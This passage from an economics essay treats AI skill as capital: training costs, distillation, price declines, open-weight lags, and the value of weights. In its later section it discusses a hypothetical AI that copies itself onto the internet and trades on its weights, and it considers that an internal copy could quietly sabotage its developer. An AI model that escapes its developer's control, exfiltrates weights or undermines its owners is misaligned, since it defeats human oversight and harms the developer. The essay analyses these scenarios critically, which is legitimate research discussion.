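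Weights are much more like the invention, because anyone who has the weights file and enough chips can run the model, copy it and train it further.

### Who pays for general training in AI

In Becker's model, a firm will not pay for general training because the trained worker can leave. An AI can't resign, and it has no wages from which to pay for its own training. So the developer pays for the training and collects the return, however general the skill is. Generality raises that return because the developer can sell the same skill to hospitals, banks and software firms at once, while a doctor can only work in one hospital at a time.

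The threat to the developer is copying. Suppose it spends 300 on training a model and earns 100 a month until someone else offers the same skill. Competition then pushes the price down to the cost of running a copy, and the developer earns nothing. It needs a three-month lead to recover its money. If rivals catch up in two months, it loses 100, and a developer that foresaw this would not train the model.

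Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power try to catch up, for example by reproducing the leaders' methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

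Another way to copy a rival model's skill is to train a model on its answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this with Claude. The copies are imperfect, especially small ones. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5 percent on a set of very hard science questions. A model of similar size trained on R1's answers scored 62.1 percent, and a much smaller one scored 33.8 percent. Epoch guesses that the method cuts the computing power needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

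Researchers also take what they know with them when they change employers. Becker's theory applies to them in its original form, since knowing how to train a model is general human capital. Epoch estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, and that early-career salaries there are about twice DeepSeek's even after adjusting for purchasing power. A developer therefore has to keep paying researchers for their skill in training models, even though it owns the skill in the resulting weights.

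Developers have kept spending despite all this, so they presumably expect to stay ahead long enough to recoup the money. They have not yet shown that they are right. According to Epoch, research costs are the main reason AI companies are not profitable.

### Whose goals the skill serves

A skill that is useful for any goal benefits whoever sets the goal. This matters little for a worker, who can spend her wages on her own goals even when her employer directs her work. But if an AI system whose goal is to make paperclips becomes better at planning, its owner can retrain it or assign its copies to other work, and the better planning then serves the owner. The improvement advances the system's original goal only if the system keeps that goal and controls at least some of its running copies.

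Even a system that keeps its goals may gain less from a new skill if its owner can copy that skill to other systems. Suppose a company runs 100 copies of a model, one of which has the goal of making paperclips while the other 99 do different jobs. All of them bid for the same steel, and each gets a share in proportion to its skill, so the paperclip maker gets 1 percent. If it alone doubled its skill, it would get 2/101, or about 2 percent. If the company then copied the improvement to the other 99, the paperclip maker's share would fall back to 1 percent, though it might still make more paperclips from each tonne.

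The example assumes that the copies want different things. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) point out that copies of one model have identical weights and can pursue a common objective, whereas employees have their own careers to consider. A hundred copies that all wanted paperclips would have no reason to bid against each other. Present systems do not yet cooperate this reliably. Imas and colleagues cite a study in which groups of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks because they worked at cross purposes, lost information when handing work over, or failed to check results properly.

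Whether copies would share a final goal also depends on what the goal is about. Copies that each want the world to contain more paperclips all want the same thing, but copies that each want their own process to keep running compete for chips, even if there are only two of them.

A model also differs from a worker in law, because an AI system cannot own property or make contracts and so has no legal claim to what its skill earns. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, proposes giving AI systems these rights to make humans safer, on the grounds that humans and AI systems gain far more from trade than from conflict. A system with such rights would be closer to Becker's worker, because it could collect the return on improving itself. It would still differ from her as long as someone else could copy or retrain it.

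### The price of a skill that can be copied

Part of a skilled person's wage is a scarcity rent, the extra she earns because few others can do what she does. In an example by Imas and colleagues, an economy has only six programmers, and each earns 1.49, about six times the 0.25 she could get by staying out of production. Firms in the example can also run as many copies of an AI as they like, at a cost of 1 each in computing power, so nobody can charge more than 1 for a copy, however good the AI is.

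When anyone can run a skilled AI for little money, most of the return goes to the owners of whatever is still scarce. Suppose a wire mill and a skilled planner earn $100 a day together and nothing apart. If there is only one of each, their owners might split the money evenly. If anyone can run the planner for $5 a day in computing, the mill's owner pays $5 and keeps $95. The mill needs the planner's general skill as much as before, but owning that skill brings in almost nothing.

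This result depends on the assumption that any firm can run the AI for the cost of computing. A developer that keeps the AI's weights secret can charge more until a rival offers an equally good model. How much the skill is worth therefore depends on how soon rivals catch up and how fast prices fall.

Epoch AI has tracked the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score on a test. GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost $37.50 per million tokens (words or parts of words) and scored 33 percent on the same kind of science questions. By December 2024, Phi 4 scored 53 percent and cost $0.12 per million tokens. Across six tests, the price of a fixed score fell 9- to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The data end in February 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which use many more tokens per question.

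*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds that prices fell far more slowly from January 2025 to July 2026. The prices of individual models fell about 7 percent a year, and prices for constant capability fell roughly 40 percent a year. The average posted price rose slightly, so the whole decline came from newer models being better.

The 40 percent and 50-fold price falls cover different periods, but the difference in methods probably accounts for much of the gap. Epoch tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given level of skill. The newer index is based on a fit of all posted prices against capability, including those of models that a careful buyer would avoid. Epoch's figure is the better guide for an agent that needs a fixed level of skill, while the rise in average prices suggests that an agent that always wants the best model will not pay less over time.

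Prices in 2026 still fell quickly for buyers willing to switch. In July, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Luna at $1 per million input tokens, a fifth of the price of GPT-5.5, its flagship eleven weeks earlier. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), Luna beat GPT-5.5 on 7 of 10 tests of professional and multi-step work. It lost on most of the others, and scored 41.3 percent to GPT-5.5's 81.5 percent at recalling details from long texts. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI then cut Luna's price to $0.20.

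### How long a lead lasts

Anyone can download an open-weight model, which limits how long a developer can charge a premium for a given skill. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, five months after Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5.

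The lag is longer in some subjects. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, gives six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven for a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The general lag may also be longer than four months. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make the lag nearly eight months. It also notes that private testers may have used the open models through outside companies that ran them badly, which would exaggerate the gap.

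With a lag of four to eight months, the developer in the earlier example would make a profit, since it needed only three. Real developers can also go on earning after an open model catches up, because customers do not all leave at once. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming and multi-step tasks that had taken Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Both models were new, so it is too early to know how much of that revenue they will take. If Anthropic keeps most of it, customers must be paying for something besides the skill, such as reliability or the software around the model.

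Running copies also costs money. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but every answer takes more chips and electricity. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that this burden may not last, because the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly. According to Epoch's newsletter, though, computing power is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier.

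Part of the return to skill may therefore go to owners of chips instead of owners of mills. This is a problem for the objection from specific assets, because computing power is scarce but not specific to one goal.

### What an escaped AI's weights are worth

In *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, Xu and Shulman (2021) treat an AI's skill as wealth that it carries with it. They imagine that a company, Alpha, spends a trillion dollars training an AI, Alice, which then copies itself onto the internet. Alpha seems to have between a hundred and a million times Alice's resources, so it is hard to see how Alice could compete.

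They compare her to a rogue employee of a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million of his own. If his money doubled relative to the fund's every year, he would need about 13 years to match it. One commenter noted that if he earned 10 percent a year and the fund 5 percent, he would need nearly 200. But the employee also knows the fund's trading strategies, which he could sell, so what he takes with him may be worth closer to 10 percent of the fund than to the 0.01 percent that his own money represents. The clerk in the Marshall passage that Becker quotes is in a similar position when his knowledge of people and business is useful to rival firms.

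Alice's own weights are her equivalent of the trading strategies. Xu and Shulman estimate what the weights would be worth to Beta, a company that wants to enter Alpha's market.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of training Alice | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Value of a monopoly on Alice-powered models, at 1 to 3 times that cost | $1 trillion | $3 trillion |
| Total profits after Beta enters and competition halves them | $500 billion | $1.5 trillion |
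| Beta's share, at 10 to 50 percent | $50 billion | $750 billion |

Xu and Shulman give a range of $50 billion to $1.5 trillion. The top figure is twice what their own factors produce and matches the total before Beta takes its share.

To extend the argument to power over the world, they assume that investors see advanced AI coming. Investors would then bid up the cost of researchers and hardware until training a powerful model returned perhaps 3 times its cost rather than 30. The market for such models would absorb a moderate fraction of the world's wealth, and Alice would carry a share of it.

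The weakest step is the claim that profits would halve. Ben Pace, commenting on the post, pointed out that two sellers can undercut each other until the price reaches the cost of production. Xu agreed that in theory competition should push the price down to the cost of one more copy, which is very low for software, and said he had looked briefly for real data but found none. If Pace is right, the weights might be worth little to Beta, because buying them would destroy most of the profit it was paying for.

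Rival models shorten the time in which anyone can profit. Suppose Alpha's monopoly would have earned its $1 trillion to $3 trillion evenly over five years, but an open-weight model as good as Alice appears after four months. Only a fifteenth of the profits remain, so the weights are worth between about $3 billion and $50 billion to Beta. That would be a lot of money for a runaway program, but far less than a moderate fraction of the world's wealth. An eight-month lead would double the value of the weights.

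Daniel Kokotajlo defended the argument in another comment, writing that Alice controls her intellectual property because she decides what her weights do. The copy still inside Alpha could refuse to cooperate or quietly undermine the company, and possibly no amount of money would make it work fully for Alpha. In that case Alpha's copies are not really competitors, and Alice has something like the property right that Becker attributed to workers.

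But a copy that will not work for Alpha may not work for Beta either. If buyers can retrain the weights to serve them, Alice can sell the weights, but so can anyone else who has a copy. If buyers can't, only Alice controls her skill, but all she can sell is her cooperation, as a worker does. Unlike a human worker, she could do thousands of jobs at once, but she would have to compete with other developers' models that do what their owners ask. The argument requires her skill to be both saleable and exclusive, and it is hard to see how it could be both for long.

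Donald Hobson objected to this accounting, arguing that theft or sabotage can put a company's money and machines to someone else's use, and that a decisive technology might need only insight and ordinary laboratory equipment. On his view, the market price of Alice's weights is a poor guide to what she could do with them herself.

### An asset that everyone can hold

These considerations partly support the reply from general skill. An AI's skill transfers between owners better than a press or a mill does, because a copy works equally well for anyone with the same chips and software. It also transfers between goals, to the extent that retraining works. Transfer between domains, which the reply to the different-needs objection also depends on, is still the least certain of the three. But because others can use the skill so easily, holding it gives an agent less of an advantage over them, which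 weakens the reply.

Copying also makes agents less likely to fight over skill rather than over the physical inputs they use it on, because an agent that needs only moderate skill can download it.

Another form of the lost-value objection is that theft destroys exclusivity. Stolen weights work just as well for the thief, unlike a printing press that has to be moved. But if a model earns $100 a day for a single seller and competition would leave two sellers with $25 each, the thief collects a quarter of what the owner used to earn, the same ratio as for the printing press. This matters to a thief who wants to sell the skill, but one who wants to use it loses nothing unless the skill was valuable for beating people who now have it too.

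This reasoning is weakest at the frontier, where skill can stay scarce. Epoch notes that leading companies could keep their best models private and use them to speed up their own research, which may widen their lead in the next few years. If an AI system controlled such a model, the months before rivals caught up might be enough for some purposes. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. An agent with a four-month lead in skills like these might do a great deal of harm, though the lead would matter little to one that wanted to make paperclips for fifty years.
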